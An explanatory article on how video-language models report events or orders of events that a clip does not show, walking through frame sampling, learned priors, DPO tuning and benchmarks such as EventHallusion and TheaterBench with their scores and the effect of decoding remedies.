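# Event and temporal-order hallucination tests for video-language models

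## How a video model can describe an event it did not see

A video-language model is a language model that takes sampled video frames as well as text and answers in text. People use these models to caption clips, search footage and answer questions about recordings. One of their persistent faults is to report the event that usually goes with a scene when the clip shows something else. *EventHallusion* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024), a collection of test clips and questions, gives the example of a girl with a bicycle she is not riding. Two models of the time, Video-LLaVA and ShareGPT4Video, answer that she is sitting on the bicycle and riding it. Both identify the girl and the bicycle correctly and get only the action wrong.

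An error like this can start at several points between the clip and the answer.

### From frames to an answer

A video model receives only the frames that a sampler picks from the clip. *LLaVA-OneVision-2* (2026) reports that most open models of around eight billion parameters keep 8 to 32 evenly spaced frames and discard the rest. Gemini models sample one frame per second by default, according to Google's documentation. Several recent Gemini models also offer an "agentic" mode, in which the model chooses which stretches of the video to load and at what frame rate. Sampling can miss unusual events because many of them are short. Eight frames from a one-minute clip are about eight seconds apart, so a person can slip and get up again between two of them.

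A vision encoder, a neural network for images, then turns the frames into numerical vectors, and a small connector network converts these into tokens, the units that a language model reads. In Qwen3-VL, an open model family from Alibaba, the connector merges each two-by-two block of visual features into one token, as the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes. Many systems use an encoder built for still images. Such an encoder takes little compute and recognises things well, but it leaves later parts of the system to model time, according to the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026). As Kim, Kim and Choi (2026) explain in *V-JEPA-LM*, if every token depends on a single frame, playing the clip backwards changes the order of the tokens but not their contents. A token like this can represent a hand on a half-open door, but not whether the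 door is opening. Encoders that process several frames jointly, such as the V-JEPA family, can represent the direction of change in the tokens themselves.

With a frame-by-frame encoder, then, the language model has to get the order of events from somewhere else. Rahman (2026), in *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?*, distinguishes three routes:

- **Timestamps in the text.** Keye-VL-2.0 treats each sampled frame as a separate image and puts a plain-language timestamp before it, according to the *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026). Qwen3-VL does much the same for groups of frames, with strings such as "3.0 seconds".
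- **Position codes.** These are numbers attached to tokens that affect how the tokens interact. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes codes tied to absolute time. The Qwen team dropped that scheme in Qwen3-VL, partly because long videos produced very large and sparse position numbers.
- **The sequence of the frames.** In most language models each token can draw on the tokens before it and not on those after it, a rule known as causal attention. What the model computes for frame five can therefore include frame four, but not the other way round, and this asymmetry carries order.

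Models differ in whether they infer the order of events from the sequence of frames or from position codes. Shi, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Causality Matters*, found that Qwen2.5-VL relies mainly on the sequence of frames and hardly at all on position codes. Rahman found that Qwen3-VL also relies on the frame sequence, whereas Molmo2, whose visual tokens can attend to both earlier and later ones, relies on position codes. A test that disrupts only one of these sources can therefore affect one model but not another.

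In the last step, the instruction, the video tokens and the question are joined into a single sequence, and the language model continues it one token at a time, choosing each token from a probability distribution. The probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives answer $A$ to question $Q$ about clip $V$ is usually written $\pi_\theta(A \mid V, Q)$. The architecture does not guarantee that this probability changes much when $V$ changes.

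### Two sources of priors

A model's prior is the probability it gives a description before it uses the video. Zhang and colleagues trace it to two stages of training. Developers first train the language model on text, where "person drinks coffee" is a common event, so the phrase is likely from the start. They then train the model to connect pictures with words. Good video-text data is expensive, so much of this training uses still images with captions. Images of people with bicycles tend to have captions about riding, so a bicycle in the picture makes the word "riding" more likely.

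Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MoHallBench*, put numbers on such associations. They count labels in Charades, a dataset of filmed everyday activities, and compute how often a verb $v$ goes with an object $o$:

$$P(v \mid o) = \frac{N(o,v)}{\sum_{v'} N(o,v')}, \qquad \mathrm{PMI}(o,v) = \log\frac{P(v \mid o)}{P(v)}$$

Here $N(o,v)$ is the number of times the object $o$ and the verb $v$ occur together, and the sum runs over all verbs $v'$ that occur with the object. The second quantity, pointwise mutual information (PMI), corrects for verbs such as "hold" that occur with nearly every object. If "drink" makes up 30% of the actions with a cup and 3% of all actions, its PMI is $\log 10$, about 2.3. If "hold" makes up 30% of both, its PMI is zero, because holding is as common with a cup as it is overall.

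Chen and colleagues apply the same two measures to scenes and actions, and they also count how often one action comes before or after another. Someone who picks up a cup usually drinks before putting it down, so a model that has learned this sequence may report the drink even when the clip doesn't show it. The counts come from one dataset, which stands in for the tested models' training data. The models may have learned different patterns from the data they were actually trained on.

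Ordinary training does little to stop a model from describing events it did not see. Kim and colleagues argue that a caption names only a few attributes of its clip, and that a model lowers its training loss by matching those. A single frame is often enough to match them.

*HII-DPO* (2026) gives a compact formula for how the prior and the picture combine. It concerns objects in images, but it carries over to events in clips. Let $z = 1$ mean that the event happened and $z = 0$ that it did not, let $v$ be the visual input and $x$ the text:

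$$\log\frac{p(z{=}1 \mid x,v)}{p(z{=}0 \mid x,v)} = \underbrace{\log\frac{p(v \mid z{=}1,x)}{p(v \mid z{=}0,x)}}_{\text{visual evidence}} + \underbrace{\log\frac{p(z{=}1 \mid x)}{p(z{=}0 \mid x)}}_{\text{prior}}$$

Suppose the prior odds are 20 to 1 that a person with a bicycle is riding it. If the frames favour "not riding" by 5 to 1, riding is still more likely, by 4 to 1. If they favour it by 100 to 1, "not riding" is more likely, by 5 to 1. Relying on a prior can therefore be reasonable, and when frames are blurred or missing it gives the best available guess. Problems arise when the model follows the prior despite clear frames, or when the sampler has dropped the frames that would have shown what happened. *When Perception Collides with Priors* (Tong, Cui and colleagues, 2026) points to these gaps between sampled frames as something that pushes models towards their priors. *NOAH* (2025)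 goes further and calls errors from expected storylines unavoidable as long as models take sampled frames. That seems too strong for short clips in which the sampled frames show the event.

### Hallucinations, items and rare events

An event hallucination is a report of an action or event that the clip does not show. *Mitigating Object and Action Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Self-Augmented Contrastive Alignment* (2025) formally defines an action hallucination as any action verb in the model's description that is not on a list of every action in the video. A typical case is "she drinks the coffee" for a clip in which a woman only carries the cup to the sink.

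In an order hallucination, a model reports events in an order, or with a direction of change, that the clip does not show. For example, a man pours milk into a bowl and then adds cereal, but the model reports that he added the cereal first. Checking only which actions the model reports would miss this error, because both actions happened. *CounterVid* (Poppi, Uzkent and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats wrong actions and wrong order as separate failures.

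A test item consists of a question, its clip and its correct answer. An item is prior-consistent if the answer that the prior favours is correct, as when the clip shows a man riding a bicycle and the question is whether he is riding it. If the clip instead shows him pushing the bicycle, the same question makes a prior-violating item, because the favoured answer is now wrong. T V, Khosla and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* that the prior and the video mostly agree in ordinary footage. A right answer on such footage therefore does not show whether the model used the video.

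A tester can find out which answer the prior favours by asking the question with blank frames or no video, which is called the blind condition. This works best when the question names the objects. "Is the man riding the bicycle?" triggers the association between bicycles and riding without any picture, but "What is happening?" does not. The blind condition also misses any association that only the sight of a bicycle triggers.

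A rare event is a different matter. It is an event that people judge uncommon, which describes the clip and leaves open what anyone asks about it. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, kept a clip as rare only if three annotators all agreed. Rare clips can carry easy questions and everyday clips can carry hard ones:

| | Prior-consistent item | Prior-violating item |
|---|---|---|
| **Common event** | A man rides a bicycle. "Is he riding it?" Yes. | A woman washes a coffee cup. "Is she drinking coffee?" No. |
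| **Rare event** | A dog rides a skateboard. "Is the animal a dog or a giraffe?" A dog. | A dog rides a skateboard. "Is the dog walking?" No. |

*EventHallusion* contains everyday clips with questions about a different common event that did not happen. A score on rare clips can also combine items where the model's prior helps with items where it hurts, and the average alone does not separate them.

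### Preference tuning and the DPO loss

Preference tuning is further training on pairs in which a label marks one answer, or one clip, as better than the other. The commonest form is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced for text models. Earlier methods first trained a separate reward model to score answers and then used reinforcement learning to raise the language model's scores. DPO skips the reward model and minimises a single loss:

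$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_w) - \beta\log\rho(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

- $x$ is the input. For a video model it is the clip and the question together, $(V, Q)$.
- $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one.
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of such triples, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it.
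- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives answer $y$ to input $x$, and $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters.
- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the base model, which is the model before the preference tuning.
- $\rho(y)$ is the ratio of the two probabilities. It is above 1 if the model in training finds answer $y$ likelier than the reference model does.
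- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how closely training holds the model to the reference. A larger value holds it closer.
- $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

At the start the two models are identical, so both ratios equal 1 and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the difference inside $\sigma$ is about 0.14 and the loss falls to 0.63. Each update pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected one down, most strongly for the pairs that the model ranks most wrongly relative to the reference. The loss depends only on the gap between the two log ratios, so it can fall even when the chosen answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor.

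During preference training, a model can reduce its loss using any difference between the chosen and rejected answers, even one that doesn't depend on the video. If the chosen answer is more likely in general, training may strengthen the model's prior instead of its use of the video.

*Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (2026) makes this point about models that read pathology slides. Both answers concern the same slide, but one is still more likely given the question alone, so the loss can fall without the model reading the tissue. The concern goes back at least to *mDPO* (2024), in which Wang, Zhou and colleagues removed every image from a preference dataset and found that DPO helped a small image model about as much as before. They called the problem unconditional preference.

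Poppi and colleagues pair two clips with the same question and answer. The answer is right for one clip and wrong for the other. A model that ignores the video gives the answer the same probability for both clips, so it gains nothing.

### Question formats and chance levels

Scores mean little without the score that guessing would earn, and this depends on the format.

| Format | Typical question | Score from random guessing |
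|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | "Is the person drinking coffee?" | 50% |
| Two yes/no questions, both answers required | The same question and its negation | 25% |
| Multiple choice | "Which action does the video show?" | 50% with two options, 25% with four |
| Ordering | "Put these events in order." | 17% for three events, 4% for four |
| Free description | "Please describe this video in detail." | No fixed level; close to zero |

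The ordering figures are 1 in $K!$, where $K!$ is the number of ways to arrange $K$ events. They apply when the whole sequence has to be right.

However, models seldom guess at random. Many have a response bias, a tendency to give one answer, usually "yes", whatever the clip shows. A model that always answers "yes" scores 50% on a balanced set and zero on a set of misleading questions whose correct answers are all "no". Chen and colleagues therefore use equal numbers of positive and negative samples and ask about each action twice, once whether the video shows it and once whether the video shows no one doing it. Similarly, a model that always gives the customary order of events is right on every ordinary clip and wrong on every rearranged one, rather than right 1 time in $K!$ as random guessing would predict.

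Wrong answers on a multiple-choice test can help show why a model failed. Chen and colleagues often offer four options: the true action, an action that the prior favours, a random action and "None of these". If the model chose among the wrong options at random, a third of its errors would be the action the prior favours. A much larger share suggests that the prior caused the errors.

A yes/no question also suggests the event by naming it. Asking for a free description avoids this, but the description then has to be judged. Zhang and colleagues give the description and a reference answer to another language model, GPT-4o, and ask whether the description is correct. Chen and colleagues cut the outcome from a clip, such as the landing after a jump, and use a language model with manual review to check whether the description mentions it anyway. A description too vague to mention the unusual event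 would fail Zhang's test, whereas Chen's test passes a description that stops before the missing landing.

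## Tests with filmed rare events

A tester can catch a model answering from its prior by showing it real footage of something the prior gets wrong. EventHallusion, the collection with the girl and the bicycle, works this way. Zhang and colleagues could not reuse datasets such as ActivityNet because those sample everyday life, where people with bicycles mostly ride them. FunQA, an earlier collection of humorous, creative and magic clips, has plenty of surprising footage. But it tests how deeply a model understands the footage, while EventHallusion tests only whether the model can tell what happened. A model could see what happened in a magic trick and still fail to explain it.

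### Clips and questions

Zhang and colleagues gathered 400 clips by hand from public video platforms, though Cai, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Video Hallucinations via Attention-Guided Representation Perturbation*, count 397 in the benchmark. Every clip had to show its objects and their interactions clearly, in one scene without cuts, so wrong answers should not come from blurry footage or confusing edits. Zhang and colleagues also blurred any captions so that a model could not read the event off the screen. Blurring does not help if a model was trained on the same clip or its title, which is a growing risk for public clips that have been in a public benchmark since 2024.

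The clips fall into three groups, which the paper calls "Entire", "Interleave" (or "Mix", in another version) and "Misleading":

| Group | Clips | Yes/no questions | What the clips show | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 109 | 114 | A rare event from start to finish | A sheep rides a skateboard |
| Mixed | 193 | 193 | An ordinary scene, then something unexpected | A child watches a beluga, which suddenly opens its mouth and scares the child |
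| Misleading | 95 | 102 | An everyday event, with a question about a different one | Someone repairs a bicycle wheel; the question is whether they are riding |

The question counts for each group follow from the published percentages, and they add up to the 409 questions that Cai and colleagues report.

The collectors picked the rare and mixed clips because such events seldom happen in daily life, but the events may still be common in a model's training data. Skateboarding animals, for example, are popular online, so web video used for training may include many of them. Only a blind run of each question, without the video, would show which answer is more likely under a given model's prior.

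Each model does two tasks, one of which is answering yes/no questions. Questions in the misleading group name a specific event, such as "Is the person in the video sitting on a bicycle and riding it?" The published examples from the mixed group all use the same general question, "Did any accident or anything unexpected happen in the video?" Scoring uses only the first word of the reply, and any word other than "yes" or "no" counts as wrong. VideoChat2, an open model, followed the format on only 83% of questions, so up to 17 percentage points of its error may be unrelated to how well it understands video.

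In the other task the model gets the prompt "Please describe this video in detail." GPT-4o then compares the description with the annotated event, ignoring mistakes about objects and surroundings. Its instructions differ by group:

- For rare clips, the described event must be consistent with the annotated one.
- For mixed clips, the description only has to mention the unexpected event. It may also contain any number of invented ones.
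- For misleading clips, the description must match the annotated event and contain nothing unrelated to it.

For instance, GPT-4o marked Video-LLaVA's answer on the skateboarding sheep as wrong because it described a goat walking along a pavement with a skateboard under its legs. The animal and the skateboard are nearly right but the action is wrong, which is the kind of error the test is meant to catch.

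### Scores of the 2024 models

Zhang and colleagues tested eight open models and two closed ones. These are the accuracies, in per cent, of seven of the ten, from the version of the paper that uses the label "Interleave":

| Model | Rare, yes/no | Rare, description | Mixed, yes/no | Mixed, description | Misleading, yes/no | Misleading, description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.8 | 34.9 | 90.7 | 54.9 | 92.2 | 83.2 |
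| Gemini 1.5 | 70.2 | 38.5 | 77.7 | 40.9 | 96.1 | 80.0 |
| VILA | 53.5 | 20.2 | 62.2 | 17.6 | 83.3 | 80.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 49.1 | 9.2 | 81.3 | 4.7 | 71.6 | 46.3 |
| LLaMA-VID | 30.7 | 16.5 | 99.0 | 7.8 | 43.1 | 43.2 |
| Video-LLaVA | 30.7 | 8.3 | 67.4 | 7.3 | 41.2 | 46.3 |
| ShareGPT4Video | 11.4 | 0.0 | 93.8 | 5.2 | 6.9 | 30.5 |

The closed models did better overall, even though they received 8 frames of each clip and the open models received at least 12.

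Yes/no questions and descriptions give very different results for the same model. GPT-4o answered 175 of the 193 mixed questions correctly but mentioned the unexpected event in only 106 descriptions. LLaMA-VID answered 191 correctly and mentioned the event in 15 descriptions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the question works as a cue, prompting the model to look for an accident it would otherwise overlook. That is plausible for GPT-4o, but a simpler explanation for LLaMA-VID is that it answers "yes" to most questions.

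A description can also fail without containing a hallucination. A model that described only a whale swimming in a pool would leave out the frightened child but invent nothing. Video-LLaVA's description of that clip instead includes a man photographing the whale from several angles, which looks like an event hallucination. Both descriptions would get a "no" from the judge, which checks only whether a description of a mixed clip mentions the unexpected event. GPT-4o's 45% failure rate on mixed clips therefore includes both omissions and hallucinations.

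Zhang and colleagues also argue that an ordinary opening strengthens a model's expectations, so a rare event that interrupts a common one is harder to report than a rare event alone. Seven of the eight open models scored lower on mixed descriptions than on rare ones, but GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 scored higher, GPT-4o by 20 points. The comparison is also confounded, because the judge applies different instructions to the two groups, and an interruption may last only a moment, so the sampler is more likely to miss it. Showing models the same rare moment with and without its ordinary lead-in would be a more convincing test.

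Results on the misleading group depend heavily on the model. VILA, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 handle these clips well in both tasks. ShareGPT4Video describes 29 of the 95 clips acceptably but rejects the false event in only 7 of 102 questions. Either naming the event leads the model to answer "yes", or the model answers "yes" to any question.

### What a "yes" is worth

The answer key makes these two possibilities hard to separate. Every question in the misleading group names an event that did not happen, so the correct answer is always "no". Every clip in the mixed group contains something unexpected, so the correct answer to the general question is always "yes".

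The correct answers are less clear for the rare group. Its questions are meant to lead the model to report the usual event, which would make "no" correct, but the example that Zhang and colleagues print, which asks whether a person in a black T-shirt is driving a white car, has the answer "yes". That answer may be a mistake, because all three models shown also answer "yes" and the paper presents the example as a case of hallucination. ShareGPT4Video's scores suggest that most questions in the group do need a "no". It got 94% of mixed questions right and 7% of misleading ones, so it evidently answers "yes" almost every time, and it got only 11% of the rare group right.

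Suppose the key is "yes" for all 193 mixed questions and "no" for the other 216. A model that always answers "yes" would score 193 out of 409, or 47.2%, and one that always answers "no" would score 52.8%. Three of the 2024 models have overall scores in this range: Video-ChatGPT with 47.2%, ShareGPT4Video with 49.1% and Video-LLaVA with 50.6%. A model could do at least as well without using the video. GPT-4o's 84.1% is far above what either fixed answer would score.

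Response bias also interacts with the prior differently between groups, reinforcing it in some and opposing it in others. When the question is whether someone is riding a bicycle, the prior and a general tendency to answer "yes" both favour "yes", so a wrong answer could come from either. For the question about accidents, the tendency still favours "yes", but the prior favours "no" because most gym exercises go smoothly. On a clip of a woman whose weightlifting goes wrong, Video-LLaVA and LLaVA-NeXT-Video both gave answers in line with the prior, praising or approving of how the exercise went. A strong tendency to answer "yes" could produce much of both LLaMA-VID's 99% on mixed clips and its 31% on rare ones.

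A simple control would be to ask the accident question about the 95 ordinary clips as well. The correct answer there is "no", so the control would reveal a model that agrees with everything. Paired questions with opposite correct answers, like those of Chen and colleagues, would be more thorough. *Exploring Hallucination of Large Multimodal Models in Video Understanding* (2025) uses such pairs to compute a bias score, which is the share of pairs on which the model's responses are inconsistent. This score cannot be computed for EventHallusion, which has barely more than one yes/no question per clip.

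It does allow a comparison across groups. If a model only learns to say "no" more often, for instance through preference tuning, its scores on the rare and misleading groups should rise and its mixed score should fall. Better use of the video should raise all three scores, but an overall average can hide this difference.

### Temporal contrastive decoding

Zhang and colleagues also propose temporal contrastive decoding, a remedy that needs no training. The model processes the clip twice, once with the normal number of frames and once with fewer. The version with fewer frames still shows the objects and the scene but less of the movement, so the model's answer should rely more on the prior. Subtracting that answer from the normal one should remove some of the prior's influence.

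The subtraction works on logits, the raw scores that a model gives each possible next token before it turns them into probabilities. Let $z_m(y)$ be the logit of token $y$ when the model sees $m$ frames, and $z_{m'}(y)$ its logit with the smaller number $m'$. The adjusted logit is

$$\tilde z(y) = (1+\alpha)\,z_m(y) - \alpha\,z_{m'}(y)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. The experiments use $\alpha = 1$. Suppose that with 32 frames the logits are 2.0 for "yes" and 1.8 for "no", so the model would say "yes". With 8 frames they are 2.5 and 1.0. The adjusted values are $2 \times 2.0 - 2.5 = 1.5$ for "yes" and $2 \times 1.8 - 1.0 = 2.6$ for "no", and the answer flips. Movement in the extra frames had made "yes" less likely, and the formula extrapolates that change.

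Subtraction could also promote nonsense tokens that score very low on the sparse version. So the method considers only tokens whose probability, given the normal frames, is at least a tenth of the most likely token's.

All three models in the experiment improved overall, but by modest amounts:

| Model | Frames, normal and sparse | Rare | Mixed | Misleading | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 32 and 8 | 49.1 → 50.9 | 81.3 → 84.5 | 71.6 → 74.5 | 69.9 → 72.6 |
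| VideoChat2 | 16 and 4 | 16.7 → 17.5 | 58.5 → 60.6 | 22.5 → 25.5 | 37.9 → 39.9 |
| VILA | 12 and 8 | 53.5 → 50.9 | 62.2 → 71.0 | 83.3 → 84.3 | 65.0 → 68.7 |

VILA's result is the most uneven. It gained 17 questions in the mixed group and one in the misleading group, and lost three in the rare group. A net loss of three questions out of 114 is too small to show that the method harms answers about rare events. Nearly all of VILA's overall gain comes from questions whose answer is "yes", so it does not show that VILA recognizes rare events better in general.

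The method may help little on the rare group. If a sheep is on a skateboard for the whole clip, 8 frames show it about as well as 12 do. The model's answer to the sparse version then reflects much of the same evidence, and the method subtracts that evidence along with the prior. In a mixed clip, dropping frames is more likely to remove the unexpected moment, so the subtraction takes away less of the evidence for it. Zhang and colleagues conclude only that clips which are rare throughout are harder. They also found that, with LLaVA-NeXT-Video, the gain was steady when the sparse version had 4 to 16 frames but shrank when it had 2.

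### Scores from 2026

Cai and colleagues report more recent scores, but only for fairly small open models, so they are limited evidence about the strongest models of 2026. Each score combines the 409 yes/no questions with 302 descriptions of rare and mixed clips, and a newer judge, gpt-5.6-luna, replaces GPT-4o. With ordinary decoding, Qwen2.5-VL scored 49.2% with 7 billion parameters and 40.2% with 3 billion. LLaVA-NeXT-Video scored 32.9% and Video-LLaVA 23.4%.

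These numbers look much worse than the 2024 ones, partly because of the pooling. A model that answered every yes/no question correctly but gave no acceptable descriptions would score 57.5%. Pooling the 2024 results in the same way gives GPT-4o 68.6%, LLaVA-NeXT-Video 42.9% and Video-LLaVA 32.3%. With both years pooled, the two models that appear in both papers still scored 9 to 10 points lower in 2026.

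A stricter judge cannot explain the whole drop. Video-LLaVA gave 166 correct answers in total in 2026. Even if all of them were answers to yes/no questions, its yes/no accuracy would be only 40.6%, compared with 50.6% in 2024. The same calculation gives LLaVA-NeXT-Video at most 57.2%, compared with 69.9%. Something else in the set-up must differ, perhaps the model version, the frames or the way a script reads the answers. A difference of a few points between two papers' EventHallusion scores therefore means little. Some papers also measure different quantities. *Relaxing Anchor-Frame Dominance for Mitigating Hallucinations in Video Large Language Models* (2026), for example, reports accuracy on the yes/no questions alone.

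Comparisons within one paper are safer. Cai and colleagues reran temporal contrastive decoding next to two related methods. MotionCD contrasts the clip with its reversed version. Their own method, ARP-CD, adjusts the model's internal representation of the frames until the model pays less attention to them, and then subtracts the resulting answer. They also ran all three on VideoHallucer, a broader test with 976 pairs of questions. A pair there counts only if the model answers both a basic question and a misleading one correctly, which makes a fixed "yes" or "no" far less useful. The table gives the change in percentage points from ordinary decoding, with EventHallusion first and VideoHallucer second:

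| Model | Temporal contrastive decoding | MotionCD | ARP-CD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | +2.8 / −3.0 | +3.2 / −10.2 | +11.3 / +1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +2.1 / −0.3 | +3.5 / −7.6 | +3.1 / +1.3 |
| Video-LLaVA | +1.4 / −0.9 | +13.2 / −3.8 | +11.8 / +4.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | +2.0 / −1.9 | +1.6 / −3.8 | +19.3 / −0.7 |

Temporal contrastive decoding raised every EventHallusion score and lowered every VideoHallucer score, while roughly doubling the time per answer. MotionCD shows the same pattern with larger losses. This may be because the methods partly change how readily a model answers "yes" or "no", which can help on an unpaired test and hurt on a paired one. Another possible explanation is that VideoHallucer also covers objects and outside facts, and a method designed to bring out movement may do worse on those.

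The evidence for ARP-CD is stronger, since it improved three of the four models on both tests. The exception was LLaVA-NeXT-Video, which had the largest gain, 19 points on EventHallusion, but dropped slightly on VideoHallucer, where its 26.4% with ordinary decoding was already close to the 25% expected from random guessing. The pooled EventHallusion score does not show whether the 19 points came from questions whose correct answer is "yes", questions whose correct answer is "no" or the free descriptions.

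## Tests with generated impossible events

Footage of rare events is slow to collect, and some of these events are common in training data. Impossible events mostly avoid the second problem, but filming one, such as a half-eaten cookie growing back, requires special effects. Testers therefore use video generators, which produce a clip from a written prompt. The prompt can keep all but one aspect of a scene ordinary, so the tester chooses which expectation the clip breaks.

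Video generators are also biased toward ordinary events, so they often fail to produce the impossible ones requested. *Impossible Videos* (Bai, Ci and Shou, 2025) tested ten generators on 260 prompts for impossible scenes. The best, Mochi 1, produced clips that both looked good and followed the prompt only 37.3% of the time. OpenAI's Sora made good-looking clips 98.4% of the time, but only 26.0% of its clips showed the impossible event. Many failed clips contained the right objects behaving normally. A tester who relied on the prompt would mark a model wrong for correctly describing such a clip, so the clips need careful checking.

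### How TheaterBench makes its clips

TheaterBench, which Tong and colleagues released in November 2026, puts an impossible event in the middle of an ordinary scene. A language model writes a realistic script around one of more than 400 objects, then rewrites only the middle to make it impossible. In one script, a nervous man walks up to a podium, adjusts the microphone and sets off a screech of feedback, then winces and recoils. In the rewritten version, the microphone grows scales and a human mouth and screams at him. The impossible event takes up 40% of the clip, and the ordinary opening and ending take up 30% each. The video generators Sora 2 and Veo 3.1 turn the scripts into clips of eight or ten seconds.

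Automatic checks kept 8.6% of the candidates, which implies that the pipeline started with about 14,000. In one check, a model describes frames from the clip, combines the descriptions into a story and judges whether the story is surreal and matches the script. If the story is surreal but doesn't match, the pipeline rewrites the script to fit the clip. This stage rejected 63.2% of the generated clips, nearly always because of the middle part.

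Another model then answered each question in the blind condition, and Tong and colleagues kept the question only if that model picked the ordinary event. Each remaining question about what the video shows is therefore a prior-violating item, at least for the model that did the filtering. People then answered the remaining 1,206 items, and the final set contains the 984 that they answered correctly.

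Each clip comes with three questions, all with four options:

- **What the video shows.** The model reads how the clip begins and ends and has to pick what happened in between "according to the video". In the example the answer is the screaming microphone. The other options are the screech of feedback and two invented events.
- **What common sense says.** The options stay the same, but the instruction is to ignore the video. The answer is now the screech of feedback.
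- **What fits both.** The model has to pick the event that occurs in the video and could also occur in reality, such as the man walking up to the podium.

Only the first question directly measures event hallucination. A model that picks the screaming microphone in answer to the second has failed to follow an instruction, but it has not described the clip incorrectly.

### Flexibility and polarization

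Tong and colleagues summarise the answers in two scores. Let $S_P$ be the percentage of correct answers about what the video shows, where P stands for perception, and $S_C$ the percentage for common sense, or cognition. Let $N_{\text{all}}$ be the number of clips on which the model gets all three questions right, and $N_{\text{any}}$ the number on which it gets at least one right. Then

$$\text{flexibility} = \frac{N_{\text{all}}}{N_{\text{any}}} \times 100, \qquad \text{polarization} = \frac{S_P - S_C}{S_P + S_C} \times 100$$

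A positive polarization index means the model is better at following the video than at following common sense, and a negative index means the opposite. For InternVL3.5, an open model, $S_P$ is 28.8 and $S_C$ is 61.3. The difference is −32.5 and the sum is 90.1, so the index is −36.1. Its flexibility is 2.6, which means it answered all three questions correctly for at most 26 of the 984 clips.

Tong and colleagues also generated ordinary clips as a control. The table compares the two kinds for six of the eleven models:

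| Model | Video question, normal clips | Video question, surreal clips | Common sense, surreal clips | Fits both | Flexibility | Polarization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.5 | 87.7 | 81.8 | 75.5 | 55.0 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100.0 | 74.1 | 96.8 | 69.3 | 54.7 | −13.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 95.6 | 51.8 | 70.9 | 24.7 | 6.6 | −15.6 |
| LLaVA-Video | 97.2 | 72.6 | 27.7 | 10.8 | 1.0 | 44.8 |
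| InternVL3.5 | 96.7 | 28.8 | 61.3 | 32.7 | 2.6 | −36.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-Flash | 96.7 | 30.6 | 70.9 | 51.1 | 5.4 | −39.7 |

InternVL3.5 scores 68 points lower on surreal clips than on normal clips, and Gemini 3 Flash scores 6 points lower. The questions about normal clips are prior-consistent items. On surreal clips, InternVL3.5 chose the ordinary event in 97.0% of its wrong answers to the video question, far more than the third expected by chance, so most of these errors probably come from the prior.

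The first two questions have the same options and differ only in the instruction. A model that ignores the instruction will give the same answer to both and can be right on only one of them, so its two scores cannot add up to more than 100. The scores add up to 100.3 for LLaVA-Video, 101.5 for Qwen3-VL-Flash and 90.1 for InternVL3.5, but 169.5 for Gemini 3 Flash. Tong and colleagues noticed that models often give the same answer to both instructions. For the weaker models, the polarization index therefore mostly reflects which answer they give regardless of the instruction.

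On normal clips, both instructions lead to the same answer, so the models' compliance there doesn't rule out a failure to follow instructions, as Tong and colleagues argue it does. Their experiment with captions is better evidence. They replaced each video with a written description of at least 2,000 tokens, of which only 30 to 50 words described the impossible event. InternVL3.5 then scored 99.2 on the video question and 98.8 on common sense, and LLaVA-Video scored 98.5 and 99.1. Both models can evidently tell the two instructions apart and accept an impossible event when it is described in text. But the caption states what happened in words close to those of the correct option, so the model no longer has to recognise the event from video. The result locates the problem in how the models use the video, but doesn't show whether they missed the event or detected it and gave it too little weight.

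### What hallucination remedies change

Visual contrastive decoding uses the same subtraction as temporal contrastive decoding, but in these experiments the second input is a black video, so the subtracted answer comes from the prior alone. Tong and colleagues tried it along with temporal contrastive decoding and SmartSight, which samples ten answers and keeps the one for which the model's attention collapsed least onto isolated frames. They also tried two changes to the prompt, and fine-tuning. In each cell the score on the video question comes first and the score on common sense second:

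| Method | InternVL3.5 | LLaVA-Video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8 / 61.3 | 72.6 / 27.7 |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 63.2 / 33.8 | 84.7 / 10.8 |
| Temporal contrastive decoding | 53.4 / 44.7 | 82.1 / 14.8 |
| SmartSight | 55.2 / 43.5 | 80.5 / 16.8 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 13.1 / 70.4 | 60.6 / 36.7 |
| More explicit instructions | 28.2 / 73.0 | 62.7 / 42.0 |
| Fine-tuning of the middle layers | 42.7 / 69.9 | 74.8 / 32.7 |

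All three decoding methods raise the first score and lower the second. Tong and colleagues conclude that the methods only shift a fixed bias from one side to the other.

The drop in common sense matters to someone who needs both answers, for instance to compare what happened in a clip with what normally happens. Someone who only wants to know what the clip shows is unaffected if the model also reports the screaming microphone when told to ignore the video. These methods are meant to make models follow the video, and they do that here. With visual contrastive decoding, InternVL3.5's two scores add up to 97.0, so the model may still be giving the same answer to both questions. If so, part of the drop is arithmetic, because a large gain on the first question must lower the score on the second.

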